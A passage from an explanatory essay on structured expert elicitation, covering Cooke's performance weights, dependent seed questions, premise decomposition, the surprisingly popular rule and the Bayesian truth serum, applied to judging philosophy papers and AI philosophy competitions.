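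Independent checks have also been difficult. Colson and Cooke found that other teams' programs gave different results from the standard software, EXCALIBUR, and that even the program they adopted needed corrections. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed or use the method, though they have made their data public.

### Seeds with a common cause

The accuracy formula counts every seed as a separate test of the expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when the seeds are related. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different world regions in 2016. If attacks had risen everywhere that year for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the true figures would have been higher than expected in all eight regions, and the formula would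 have counted one surprise as eight separate ones.

When seed questions are related, even a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. That figure came from 100 strongly related seeds, and the worst case with ten seeds was 14%.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In three social-science studies with 21, 18 and 20 seeds, the estimates of that number were about 11, 13 and 11. Other reasonable assumptions about how the seeds were related gave estimates from about 8 to 15. If Ben's ten seeds carried only as much information as six independent ones, his T would fall from 15.0 to 9.0, his accuracy would rise from 0.002 to 0.03, and his weight would rise from 0.5% to about 6%.

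Asking more questions of the same type does not solve the problem, just as adding judges with correlated errors does little to improve a panel. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies. When he assumed that the seeds carried 80% of their apparent information, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% of the studies. When he assumed 50%, this happened in 44% of them, and the expert with the largest weight changed in 9%. These results are hypothetical, because he estimated how the seeds were actually related only in the three social-science studies.

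The correction matters most for judging individual experts. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, the best expert scored 0.011 by the usual formula, which looks like a clear failure, but 0.107 after the correction. In Calleo's simulations, corrected weights did not improve the pooled forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. His explanation is that a score that is too harsh on everyone still takes the most weight from the worst experts.

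If the true values are higher than an expert's medians in all eight regions, the expert may be biased or the year may have been unusual. Even after the correction, the analyst cannot fully separate these explanations with only one set of true values.

### Errors that the experts share

In Cooke's original procedure, an analyst interviews each expert alone. Many organisers now hold a workshop first, where the experts clear up ambiguous wording, practise on sample questions and sometimes discuss the subject. They then answer individually, with no second round in which they could adjust their numbers towards each other's.

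A workshop can still influence the experts, and without a first round like IDEA's, the organiser has no earlier answers to compare with the final ones. Colson and Cooke found no clear relationship between holding group sessions and how well the weights worked on new seed questions. That result is about the quality of the pooled answer, so it doesn't show whether the experts reached their views separately.

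Neither keeping the experts apart nor weighting them removes the errors they share. The model scores each expert against the true answers but doesn't check whether two experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana has a colleague who trained in the same laboratory and gives exactly the same answers. The colleague gets the same scores and therefore the same weight. If the panel's only other member is an expert from elsewhere who scores equally well, the opinion Ana and her colleague share receives two-thirds of the total weight.

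Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best possible accuracy score, 0.928, on 13 seed questions. Pooling the three gave a lower score than any of them had alone, and removing one expert restored the score. That expert's medians correlated at 0.55 with those of one of the other two. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlated answers caused the drop, but do not yet know which patterns of correlation have this effect.

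The weights also add up to 1 however badly the panel performs. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the usual method still gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Scores that low should alert an analyst that the whole panel may have gone wrong, but the weights don't show this because they only compare the experts with each other.

Seed questions can reveal a shared mistake only if it affects the experts' answers to them. Suppose every member of a panel assumes that a newly discovered bacterium dies at the same temperature as its relatives. They may all do well on seed questions about the relatives and all be wrong about the new one, and performance weights cannot correct an error that everyone makes.

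Weighting can even remove some of the protection that a panel offers. In 12 of the 33 studies, the highest-scoring performance-weighted pool consisted of the best expert's answers alone, so the other experts' errors could no longer cancel out that person's mistakes.

Performance weights can give an error more influence when only some of the panel share it. Philosophy rarely supplies seed questions, but suppose the editor had some for the twelve philosophers, and the eight who missed the gap in the paper on copied minds scored twice as well as the four who saw it. Each of the eight would get 10% of the weight and each of the four 5%. The panel's average would rise from 0.57 to 0.66, and the paper would pass the editor's threshold of 0.6.

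## Turning a philosophical position into questions a panel can answer

Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model were designed for questions about quantities and events, whose answers can be checked against observations such as inspectors' records of contaminated beef or divers' counts of starfish. Philosophers have no such observations to check their answers against. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes philosophy as looking for answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers".

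Forecasters say a question resolves when an event or record settles it on terms fixed in advance. The question about copied minds never resolves. It is also hard to notice when the twelve philosophers have understood it differently, because they can all answer 0.7 even if one is judging whether copies really count once, another whether the paper is well argued, and another whether the profession will accept it.

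Editors already need better questions than this. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis and supervised the drafts. Weinberg (2026) says in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some other journals.

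### Truth, quality and agreement

A panel's score for a paper can refer to the truth of its position, the quality of its argument, or the amount of agreement among philosophers. Zeno of Elea argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slower one who has a head start. The conclusion is false and almost nobody accepts it, but the argument is very good, because mathematicians and philosophers took many centuries to explain where it goes wrong. A judge could reasonably give the argument ten out of ten for quality and the conclusion zero for truth.

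Prize judges usually assess quality. Cotton-Barratt's contest, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024, received 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The four judging criteria were whether an entry tackled an important part of the topic, offered good analysis or valuable new ideas, was clearly written, and deserved further work. None of these concerns whether an entry's main claim is true, which is sensible for a prize but makes winning only weak evidence for the winner's thesis.

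Knowing who wrote an argument can also affect its score. According to *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the fact that a human expert wrote something is evidence that its view is worth thinking about, even if an AI system could have produced the same words. This is a good reason for a busy reader to read one paper before another. It has much less force for a panelist who has checked every step, because whether "only one" follows from "exactly alike" doesn't depend on who wrote the argument. The editor can therefore hide the author's identity until the philosophers have judged the argument.

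### Six items instead of one

The editor can replace the single question about the paper on copied minds with six items.

| Item | What each philosopher writes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises | Quality |
| Premises | A probability for each one, supposing the earlier ones are true | Quality |
| Objection | The strongest objection, and the chance that it defeats the argument | Quality |
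| Novelty | The closest earlier work they know | Quality |
| Movement | The probability that copies count once, before and after reading | Truth, and the paper's effect on that judgment |
| Colleagues | The share of the panel that will accept the conclusion | Agreement |

For the first two items, someone has to write out the premises:

1. The two computers produce experiences that are exactly alike.
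2. Experiences that are exactly alike are one experience.
3. How bad the painful hour is for the world depends only on how many painful experiences it contains.

If all of these are true, running both computers is no worse than running one. But the paper contains only premises 1 and 3, and the gap four philosophers noticed is the missing premise 2. A strict reader will call the argument invalid, while a charitable reader will supply premise 2, call the argument valid, and then doubt that premise. They disagree only about how to fill in the form, so the editor has to settle the list of premises before asking about validity.

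The list of premises also shows the panel where the argument's gap is, so the editor should collect and lock each philosopher's overall probability and reasons before sending it out. Some of the eight who wrote 0.8 may then give premise 2 a probability of 0.5. This contradicts their first answer, because an argument cannot be more likely to succeed than any one of its premises is to be true. The editor then knows that they changed their minds on seeing the premise, before any colleague could influence them.

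Pensatura, a prototype described in Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026), builds this structure into software. It stores each argument as a set of joint premises plus an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and users can object to that claim separately. It also uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

A proof-checker could resolve the validity item, since it would reject any attempt to derive the conclusion from premises 1 and 3 alone. But it could not check whether the formal premises mean the same as the English ones. If someone translated "exactly alike" as "identical", premise 2 would become trivially true and the checker would accept the proof. The doubtful step would then be inside premise 1, where a reader who trusts the checker might never look for it.

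### How premises limit the conclusion

Suppose a philosopher gives the three premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, judging each by itself. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.8, so the chance that all three are true is at least 0.2. It also cannot exceed 0.5, the probability of the weakest premise. For n premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

**p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ chance that all are true ≤ smallest p**

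with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 is wide because the three numbers don't show how the premises depend on each other. Someone who thinks that identical experiences are one experience may be more likely to accept that only the number of experiences matters. In the table, panelists therefore give the probability of each premise supposing the earlier ones are true. If the philosopher's answers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance that all three premises are true is exactly 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36.

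For a valid argument, this figure is the least probability that the philosopher can consistently give the conclusion. It sets no upper limit, because copies might count once for some reason that the paper never mentions. If the philosopher thinks there is a 25% chance of that when the argument fails, then

**probability of the conclusion = 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52**

The philosopher expects the argument to fail but still thinks the conclusion is slightly more likely true than false. An editor who asked only about the conclusion would have received a probability of 0.52 and might have mistaken it for a judgment of the paper.

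Combining the answers of twelve people can lead to what philosophers and legal theorists call the discursive dilemma. Suppose four philosophers reject only premise 1 of an argument, four reject only premise 2, and four reject only premise 3. Eight of the twelve then support each premise, but no philosopher thinks the argument succeeds. Averaging probabilities has the same problem. If everyone gives 0.9 to each premise they accept and 0.1 to the one they reject, each premise averages 0.63, and the product of the averages is 0.25, although each person's own answers multiply to 0.08. The editor should therefore multiply each person's answers first, then average the results, and should pre-register that order.

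The product of the premises' probabilities also depends on how many premises there are. If they are independent, ten premises at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and ten at 0.9 give about 0.35. This is a fair warning about long arguments, but it also lets a hostile facilitator lower a paper's figure by splitting its premises. If the editor splits premise 3 into "only experiences matter" and "only their number matters", a philosopher who writes 0.8 for anything plausible will write it twice, and the combined figure for that step drops to 0.64. Comparing the product with the locked overall judgment helps to reveal this problem. When the two differ a lot, the editor should ask the philosopher which one to trust.

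### Objections, novelty and movement

Each philosopher should name the strongest objection without seeing a list. The editor can then merge the answers, as in the first round of a classical Delphi, and ask everyone how likely each objection is to defeat the argument once a defender has given the best reply. This shows both how many philosophers found an objection unaided and how many consider it fatal after reading about it, which might be four and ten on a panel of twelve. Everyone may accept an objection that only one philosopher found.

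Asking panelists "What is the closest earlier work?" is more useful than asking "Is it new?" because the editor can look up the work they name. The second question invites a guess. If one specialist names a 1990s article containing the same argument, that outweighs the opinions of eleven colleagues who thought it was original. A blank answer from someone outside the field is very little evidence that the position is new.

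To measure how far the paper should move a reader, the editor needs each philosopher's probability for the conclusion from before they open the file. Dividing a probability by one minus itself gives the odds, and

**effect of the paper = odds after reading / odds before reading**

Suppose two philosophers both give a paper's conclusion a probability of 0.5 after reading it. One started at 0.1, so their odds rose from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9. The other started at 0.6, so their odds fell from 1.5 to 1, a factor of 0.67. The first found the paper powerful, and the second found it so unconvincing that they became less confident in its conclusion. Without the earlier answers, the editor would see the same probability from both and miss this difference.

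These factors describe how far philosophers actually moved, and a fluent text can move people further than its argument justifies. The editor can check for this by comparing each philosopher's factor with their answers about the premises. If a philosopher moved by a factor of 9 but gives the argument a 0.2 chance of succeeding, the editor should ask them to explain the mismatch.

### Three precedents

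A Delphi panel can agree on what a concept includes, as the American Philosophical Association's panel on critical thinking did. Peter Facione, who ran the panel and reported its results in 1990, put six rounds of questions to 46 experts. Of these, 52% were philosophers, 22% came from education, 20% from the social sciences and 6% from the physical sciences. They agreed on six core skills, including analysis, inference and checking one's own reasoning.

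The panelists remained divided over whether critical thinking involves character. Sixty-one percent thought that dispositions such as open-mindedness are part of what "critical thinking" means, while 30% thought that the term covers only skills. Seventeen percent wanted to withhold the term from people who use the skills for unethical ends, and 52% rejected that restriction.

Facione's panel was mostly deciding how to use a term, so that schools could teach and test the same thing. Expert agreement can largely settle that kind of question, but not a question about copied minds. If 46 philosophers agreed after six rounds that copies count once, the editor would learn a lot about what philosophers think, but it would be unclear how much their agreement showed about copies.

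Marcoci and colleagues proposed in 2022 that journals run peer review as an expert elicitation, with reviewers following steps much like IDEA's. They argue that editors cannot reliably pick out the best reviewers, so protection against bias has to come from a structured and open process. They base this argument on the elicitation literature and did not test whether journals would make better decisions. Few philosophy journals could find twelve referees for each paper, but they could give two referees the six items.

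In 2026, researchers at Rethink Priorities published the Digital Consciousness Model, which breaks up the question of whether a chatbot is conscious. That question is at least as hard as the editor's. The researchers use expert ratings of whether a system has particular features, and calculate what those features imply under each of several rival views of consciousness. The final probability depends heavily on the starting one, so the shift that the evidence produces is more informative than the final figure. Splitting the question this way asks experts for judgments that are closer to factual, but it moves the philosophical dispute into the weights for the rival views, and there are no known answers to check those weights against.

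### Proxy questions that do resolve

A proxy question has a checkable answer and is used in place of a question that doesn't have one. The most useful proxy question for the editor is whether later referees will confirm the flaw that the four sceptics named.

The wording of a question affects how it resolves. Suppose the editor asks the panel how likely a fresh referee is to mention the gap without prompting. If referees resemble the panel, only one in three will notice it, so the question will usually resolve as "no" even though the flaw is real. With three referees, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But requiring only one mention would also confirm some objections that are merely popular mistakes.

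In a better version, the editor shows three fresh referees five steps from the paper and asks which ones need more support. One of the five is the step from "exactly alike" to "only one", and the panel forecasts whether at least two of the three referees will pick it. The other four steps are sound and are included so that the referees aren't led to the answer. The panel's question resolves on the day the last report arrives.

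Even so, the question measures agreement, and the referees may share the eight philosophers' blind spot. Weinberg also notes that journals have received referee reports written by AI, and a report from the model that wrote the paper would hardly be an independent opinion.

An editor who wants an answer key can use arguments whose flaws are already established. Cotton-Barratt suggests a similar approach for AI systems, a "science of philosophy" that tests models on new questions with the ground truth held back. Organisers could score human judges with the same material, though an old mistake that textbooks have explained may be easier to spot than a new one.

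Another kind of proxy compares AI work with human work. For the Manifold prediction-market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, the organiser planned to recruit three people who had studied or were studying philosophy. Each judge would rank four ideas, one from an AI system and three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. A judge passes the AI by ranking its idea third or better, and the question resolves as "yes" if at least two do.

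This is a lenient test. If the AI's idea were as impressive as the others, each judge would put it last one time in four, and at least two of the three judges would pass it 84% of the time. An idea that each judge put last half the time would pass half the time. Traders at one point gave "yes" a 15% chance, so they evidently expected the AI's ideas to do much worse than that.

The choice of comparison ideas could also decide the result. One reader on Manifold objected that an organiser could help the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, and suggested that each judge choose and summarise the ideas for the next judge. The rules include this arrangement, but they do not require hiding from the judges which idea came from the AI, so a judge's opinion of AI could still affect the ranking. Since judges rank by how impressed they are, the result would not show whether any of the ideas is true.

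### The AI Philosophy Competition

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, organised the first AI Philosophy Competition in 2026. Its aim, as quoted in *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026), was to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community". Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they produced it. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

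The essay prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and judges can award another $5,000 for creative methodologies, so nearly half the money rewards people for describing their methods. This is a sensible response to a problem that Loi (2025) describes in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*. Journals require authors to disclose help from AI, but authors who disclose it risk having reviewers dismiss their work as "AI slop". Loi argues that authors therefore have the strongest motive to understate AI's role in their most important papers.

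Loi would also have reviewers at his proposed journal check the disclosures. They would use a reproduction test to see whether an author's prompts contain enough thought to generate the arguments the author claims. This is another proxy question that reviewers can answer, at least roughly, but it concerns who contributed the ideas and doesn't assess their quality.

The competition's first twelve named judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls them good judges but notes a skew towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. If the models do better there, a strong result might not carry over to ethics or the history of philosophy. These judges may also miss the same problems, although people used to formal work may be especially good at noticing a missing premise.

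When Goodsell and Thornley announced the competition, they named judges but did not describe how the judges would score the essays. It matters whether each judge scores alone before hearing from the others. It also matters whether they read the methodology report before scoring, because a judge may mark an essay differently after learning that it took one prompt rather than three hundred. For its essay contest *How Quantum is Life?*, the physics research institute FQxI set out an order in advance. Expert judges rate anonymised finalists on relevance, interest, rigour and accessibility, then meet to choose the winners. If the AI competition's judges do likewise, publishing their first scores would show whether a winner had broad support or one judge persuaded the others.

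Autonomous AI agents can enter too, but each needs a human "custodian" who gives a real name and handles the submission without counting as the philosophical author. In October, Weinberg received a message from an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words and had no custodian. He wondered whether someone was tricking him. The case shows why the form should separate authorship from responsibility, since a judge who sees only the custodian's name would not know who wrote the essay.

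Because every essay is mainly AI-generated, the ranking alone will show which entry the judges liked best, but not how it compares with human philosophy. The Marc Sanders Foundation has since set up something closer to a comparison. It will offer two $20,000 prizes in the philosophy of mind, one that forbids AI assistance and a one-time prize that permits it (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants for the new prize must remove anything in the essay that reveals whether or how they used AI, and are on their honour to disclose any use fully.

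Weinberg thinks one aim is to compare philosophers who work with AI to those who work without it. The winning essays alone could not support that comparison, because stronger philosophers may have been more likely to enter one competition than the other. Entrants for the traditional prize also have a $20,000 incentive not to disclose any AI help. A fairer test would require the same judges to score essays from both competitions on the same items, without knowing which competition each essay came from.

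## Weighting judges when there is no answer key

If two or three of the twelve philosophers are much better than the rest at judging arguments, an equal-weight average makes too little use of their skill. Under Cooke's model, the panel would answer seed questions, whose answers are already known, and those who did best would get more weight. Philosophy has few such questions, but three kinds come close: formal points that a proof can settle, facts about what a text contains, and forecasts of, for example, opinion survey results.

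An editor who weights judges by their answers to these questions assumes that people who answer the checkable questions well also judge contested positions well (the transfer assumption). Users of Cooke's model make the same assumption, but their seed questions often closely resemble the target questions, while the editor's two tasks are much less similar.

### Formal points with a proof

The inference "Every panelist admires some logician, so there is some logician whom every panelist admires" is invalid, because each panelist may admire a different logician. An editor could place twenty similar inferences in ordinary paragraphs, half of them valid, and score each philosopher on how well they tell the valid ones from the invalid ones.

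The transfer assumption is reasonable for judgments of validity, because a philosopher who misses half the gaps in the seeds would probably also miss the gap in the paper on copied minds.

The case for weighting judges by logic scores is much weaker for the rest of the form. Once someone supplies an argument's missing premise, all twelve philosophers can agree that the argument is valid. One may then accept the conclusion because the premises look true, while another rejects a premise because the conclusion looks absurd. Both are reasoning correctly, so a logic score can't show whose starting point is better. Professional philosophers would also get nearly all the easy items right, which leaves little basis for weighting them differently, and harder items would shift the weight to logicians.

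Experiments give little support to one possible defense of transfer, that philosophical training improves judgment in general, including judgment about moral cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups', and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

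Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested philosophers and other academics on a puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley and a story about a disease in which the same outcome can be described as lives saved or as deaths. The order and wording of the cases swayed philosophers at least as much as other academics, even after a forced delay in which they were encouraged to think of other ways to describe the case. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings on order. Tobia et al. add that extraversion can predict some of philosophers' intuitions, but call the evidence limited.

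These experiments measured quick reactions to short scenarios. The editor's panelists may do better, because they read a whole paper and write down their reasons. Still, the results count against assuming that skill in one part of philosophy brings steady judgment in another. They also give an editor with several papers a reason to shuffle the reading order for each panelist.

### What a text contains

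Seed questions can test whether a philosopher knows the literature. For example, a judge might be asked whether Derek Parfit holds in *Reasons and Persons* that personal identity is what matters in survival. He denies it, as anyone can check in the book.

That knowledge matters for two items on the editor's form, the closest earlier work and the strongest objection. Someone who has read the older papers is less likely to be impressed by an old argument in new prose. Judging novelty may be the best case for unequal weights in philosophy.

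But someone can know a debate well and still be wrong about it. In a 2009 survey of philosophy faculty, 87% of the non-specialists who took a side on God's existence were atheists, compared with 21% of the specialists in philosophy of religion. The arguments may have persuaded the specialists, or religious people may be more likely to enter the field, and the survey cannot show which.

Suppose a panel with three of these specialists and nine other philosophers votes in the same proportions. With equal weights, about 70% of the vote goes to atheism. If each specialist gets five times the weight of each other member for scoring better on questions about the history of the debate, the figure falls to 46%, so differences in what the members have read reverse the panel's verdict. Religion is an extreme case, since specialists and non-specialists differed by only about 9 percentage points on average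 across the survey.

### Forecasts of what philosophers will say

The survey also asked respondents to predict its results. PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy that ran it, reports that around 23% did. The organisers considered a prize for the most accurate forecaster but decided against it because they did not want to encourage guessing.

Results like these can serve as answers to seed questions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* covers the 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. About 73% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on experience). But panelists can look these figures up, so the editor would do better to commission a short new survey. The editor also has to say in advance how to count the answers. In 2009 the figure for a priori knowledge was 71% of all respondents, but 79.5% of those who chose yes or no.

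Philosophers' predictions of their colleagues' views are inaccurate enough to leave some room for skilled forecasters to stand out. The 216 faculty members whose predictions the organisers analysed were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average. As a group they expected philosophers to split evenly on whether some truths hold by meaning alone, and the actual split was 71 to 29. People who can separate what they think from what their colleagues think do better at this kind of forecasting, and that ability is useful in a judge.

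However, it also rewards people for holding popular views. Philosophers who accepted a priori knowledge, or who would divert the trolley, tended to predict the survey more accurately (the correlations were 0.24 and 0.22). These were also two of the views whose popularity philosophers underestimated most. People who held them probably expected more of their colleagues to agree, and so came closer to the right figure. An editor who weighted philosophers by the accuracy of their forecasts would therefore partly be giving extra weight to the majority.

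A short test also gives little information about individuals. Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley (2013), in *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, asked philosophers to predict the results of four experiments on ordinary people's intuitions. One experiment asked whether a company chairman who doesn't care about the environment harms it intentionally. Between 79% and 93% of the philosophers predicted each result correctly. Liao, in *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?*, reanalysed the answers of the 237 people who had made at least three predictions and found that only 48.1% got all of them right, while 36.3% got one wrong.

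Luck can explain most of the spread in those figures. If every philosopher had the same chance of being right on each experiment, about 53% of those who answered all four would get them all right and 37% would get one wrong. An editor can therefore learn almost nothing from four questions about who the better forecasters are.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Panelists' forecasts of each other's answers can also be used to choose between answers when nobody knows which is right, as Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) do in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*.

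In one study, people answered whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicted what percentage of the others would say yes. Most said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg. They expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew that Philadelphia is the obvious guess. The average forecast for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share of the votes. The rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predict, which here is "no."

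The rule also works for the paper on copied minds. Suppose the eight philosophers who say the argument succeeds expect 90% of the panel to agree. The four sceptics know the gap is easy to miss, so they expect 60% to say "succeeds". The average forecast is 80%, but only 67% actually do, so "fails" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it.

Now suppose that seven of the twelve philosophers (58%) say that another paper's argument fails, but the panel's average forecast was that 75% would say so. "Succeeds" got 42% of the votes, more than the 25% forecast, so it wins under the rule even though most of the panel voted "fails". With this forecast, "fails" would need at least ten of the twelve votes to win.

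To see why this might be sensible, imagine that 58% of philosophers would call the argument a failure if it succeeded, because the objections to it are tempting, and 90% would if it failed. They all know both figures but not whether the argument succeeds, so they forecast that between 58% and 90% will call it a failure. In the vote, 58% do, which is the figure for an argument that succeeds. A majority vote cannot reveal this, because most philosophers say "fails" in both cases.

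The general proof is short. Let a be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and b the share who would vote for that same answer if it were wrong. People vote according to their evidence, so a is larger than b. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability p forecasts that its share will be

**pa + (1 − p)b**

which is less than a unless p is 1. The average forecast is therefore too low for the correct answer, as long as some people are unsure of it.

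Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that the same votes and confidence levels can arise whichever answer is correct, even with an unlimited number of perfect reasoners.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each person's evidence must be an independent draw from the same distribution once the truth is fixed, and the panel must be very large. Everyone must also start from the same background probabilities and know how common each piece of evidence would be under each answer. Philosophers cannot easily meet that last condition, because there are few settled cases from which to learn how many colleagues would reject an argument that in fact succeeds.

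Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies with 490 two-choice questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

Most artworks are cheap, and every judge in the art studies knew this, so a vote counted the same background knowledge once for each judge. The average art professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule helped because it in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

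The rule cut errors most, by 48%, on questions about state capitals. Each of these questions named the state's most populous city, which people often mistake for the capital. The rule is good at correcting popular mistakes of this kind. On general knowledge questions, it cut errors by 14%. Every question had a known answer, and none was philosophical.

The 2009 survey allows a rough test of the rule on philosophy. Respondents expected 72.4% of those who took a side to be physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical, and the actual figure was 67.6%. The rule would pick non-physicalism, although two-thirds of those who took a side reject it. On whether a person survives teletransportation, the forecast for "survives" was 54.5% and the result was 53.7%, so the rule would pick "dies" because of a difference smaller than the sampling error. The minority on physicalism may know something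 that the majority does not, but philosophers may also have misjudged their colleagues, in which case an editor who followed the rule would be treating that misjudgment as evidence about the mind.

### The Bayesian truth serum

A panelist can manipulate the rule by giving a dishonestly low forecast for their favourite answer, which makes its share of the vote look surprisingly high. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, discourages this by scoring both the answer and the forecast. Let xₖ be the share of the panel that gives answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A panelist who gives answer k and forecasts shares of y₁, y₂ and so on scores

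**ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)**

where α is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The first part is high if the panelist's answer is more common than people forecast. The second part is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

Suppose all twelve philosophers forecast a split of 75% for "fails" and 25% for "succeeds", but seven vote "fails" and five vote "succeeds". The first part of the score is ln(0.417/0.25), or 0.51, for the five and ln(0.583/0.75), or −0.25, for the seven. If α is 1, everyone loses 0.07 for their forecast, so the final scores are 0.44 and −0.32.

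The score rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. A philosopher who finds an argument convincing should expect more people to accept it than one who finds it unconvincing. Each should therefore expect their honest answer to be the one that turns out more common than the panel's average forecast. This holds if the others also answer honestly and the shared-knowledge assumptions are true. Prelec's version also needs a large panel, but later researchers built versions for small ones.

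An editor could add up each judge's scores over several papers and use the totals as weights. With only one paper, judges who vote the same way get the same first part of the score, so the weights give mostly the same result as the surprisingly popular rule.

### Five people who read the same wrong thing

Suppose the five philosophers who say "succeeds" have all read the same subtly mistaken reply to the main objection. They know that few others have read it, so they expect 61% of the panel to say "fails". The other seven expect 85%. The average forecast is 75%, but only seven of the twelve, or 58%, say "fails".

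The votes and forecasts are the same as in the earlier example, so the rule picks "succeeds" again, this time wrongly. The truth serum gives the five misled philosophers higher scores than the seven who are right, and if the editor uses those scores as weights, the five will also have more influence over the next paper. Neither method can distinguish a minority that knows about Harrisburg from one misled by a bad source.

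The rule also doesn't help if all twelve judges have read the faulty reply. Ten might say "succeeds" when the panel had predicted that nine would, and the rule would then select the wrong answer.

In both cases the panelists' evidence isn't independent, so the proof's assumptions are false. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". This makes the question clearer, but the editor still wants to know whether the argument succeeds.

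### Weights taken from how people answer

The repliCATS team has tried the more direct approach of weighting judges by habits that good judges might share. In *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, Wilkinson and Gould (2026) present the team's free software, which offers 29 ways to combine judgments. They compare four of them on the 25 research claims from the project's validation study.

| Who gets more weight | Area under the curve (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
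|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equal weights) | 0.936 | 0.152 |
| People with narrower ranges | 0.929 | 0.137 |
| People who give more distinct reasons | 0.891 | 0.154 |
| People who did better on a quiz beforehand | 0.942 | 0.148 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failure as 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

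All four methods classified 21 of the 25 claims correctly, and their areas under the curve differ only slightly. The figures fit a split of 12 claims with one outcome and 13 with the other, which gives 156 pairs of claims with different outcomes. On that split, equal weights put 146 pairs in the right order, quiz weights 147, range weights 145 and reason weights 139. Wilkinson and Gould warn that many participants probably knew how some of the replications had turned out, because several were infamous.

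Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate in this study, yet weighting people by their reasons made the ranking slightly worse. Counting reasons is also risky in philosophy, where one good objection can defeat an argument. If the eight philosophers who liked the paper on copied minds each list three of its merits, and the four sceptics each name only the gap, each of the eight gets three times the weight of a sceptic. The panel's average then rises from 0.57 to 0.70, and the paper passes the 0.6 threshold.

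Giving more weight to judges with narrower ranges produced the best Brier score, but people who already knew an outcome would give narrow ranges. Without Cooke's check on accuracy, Ben, the overconfident food-safety specialist, would get twice Ana's weight because his ranges are half as wide as hers.

Coherence weights depend on how consistent a person's answers are with each other. A philosopher who gives an argument a 0.8 chance of success and one of its premises a 0.5 chance of being true has broken the rules of probability by at least 0.3. The editor could subtract 0.3 from a starting weight of 1, leaving 0.7. This method is attractive because the editor can find a definite mistake without an answer key.

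An editor could give more weight to judges whose answers are coherent, but a philosopher can be coherent and wrong about every premise. If the editor compares answers about the listed premises with the overall judgments locked earlier, judges who noticed a gap in the argument on seeing the list will be given less weight, while those who still see nothing wrong will not. The editor should compare only answers given at the same stage, and returning an incoherent form to the judge for correction is probably more useful than reducing its weight. Wilkinson and Gould's comparison doesn't include coherence weights, so it offers no evidence on how well they work.

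### What would justify unequal weights

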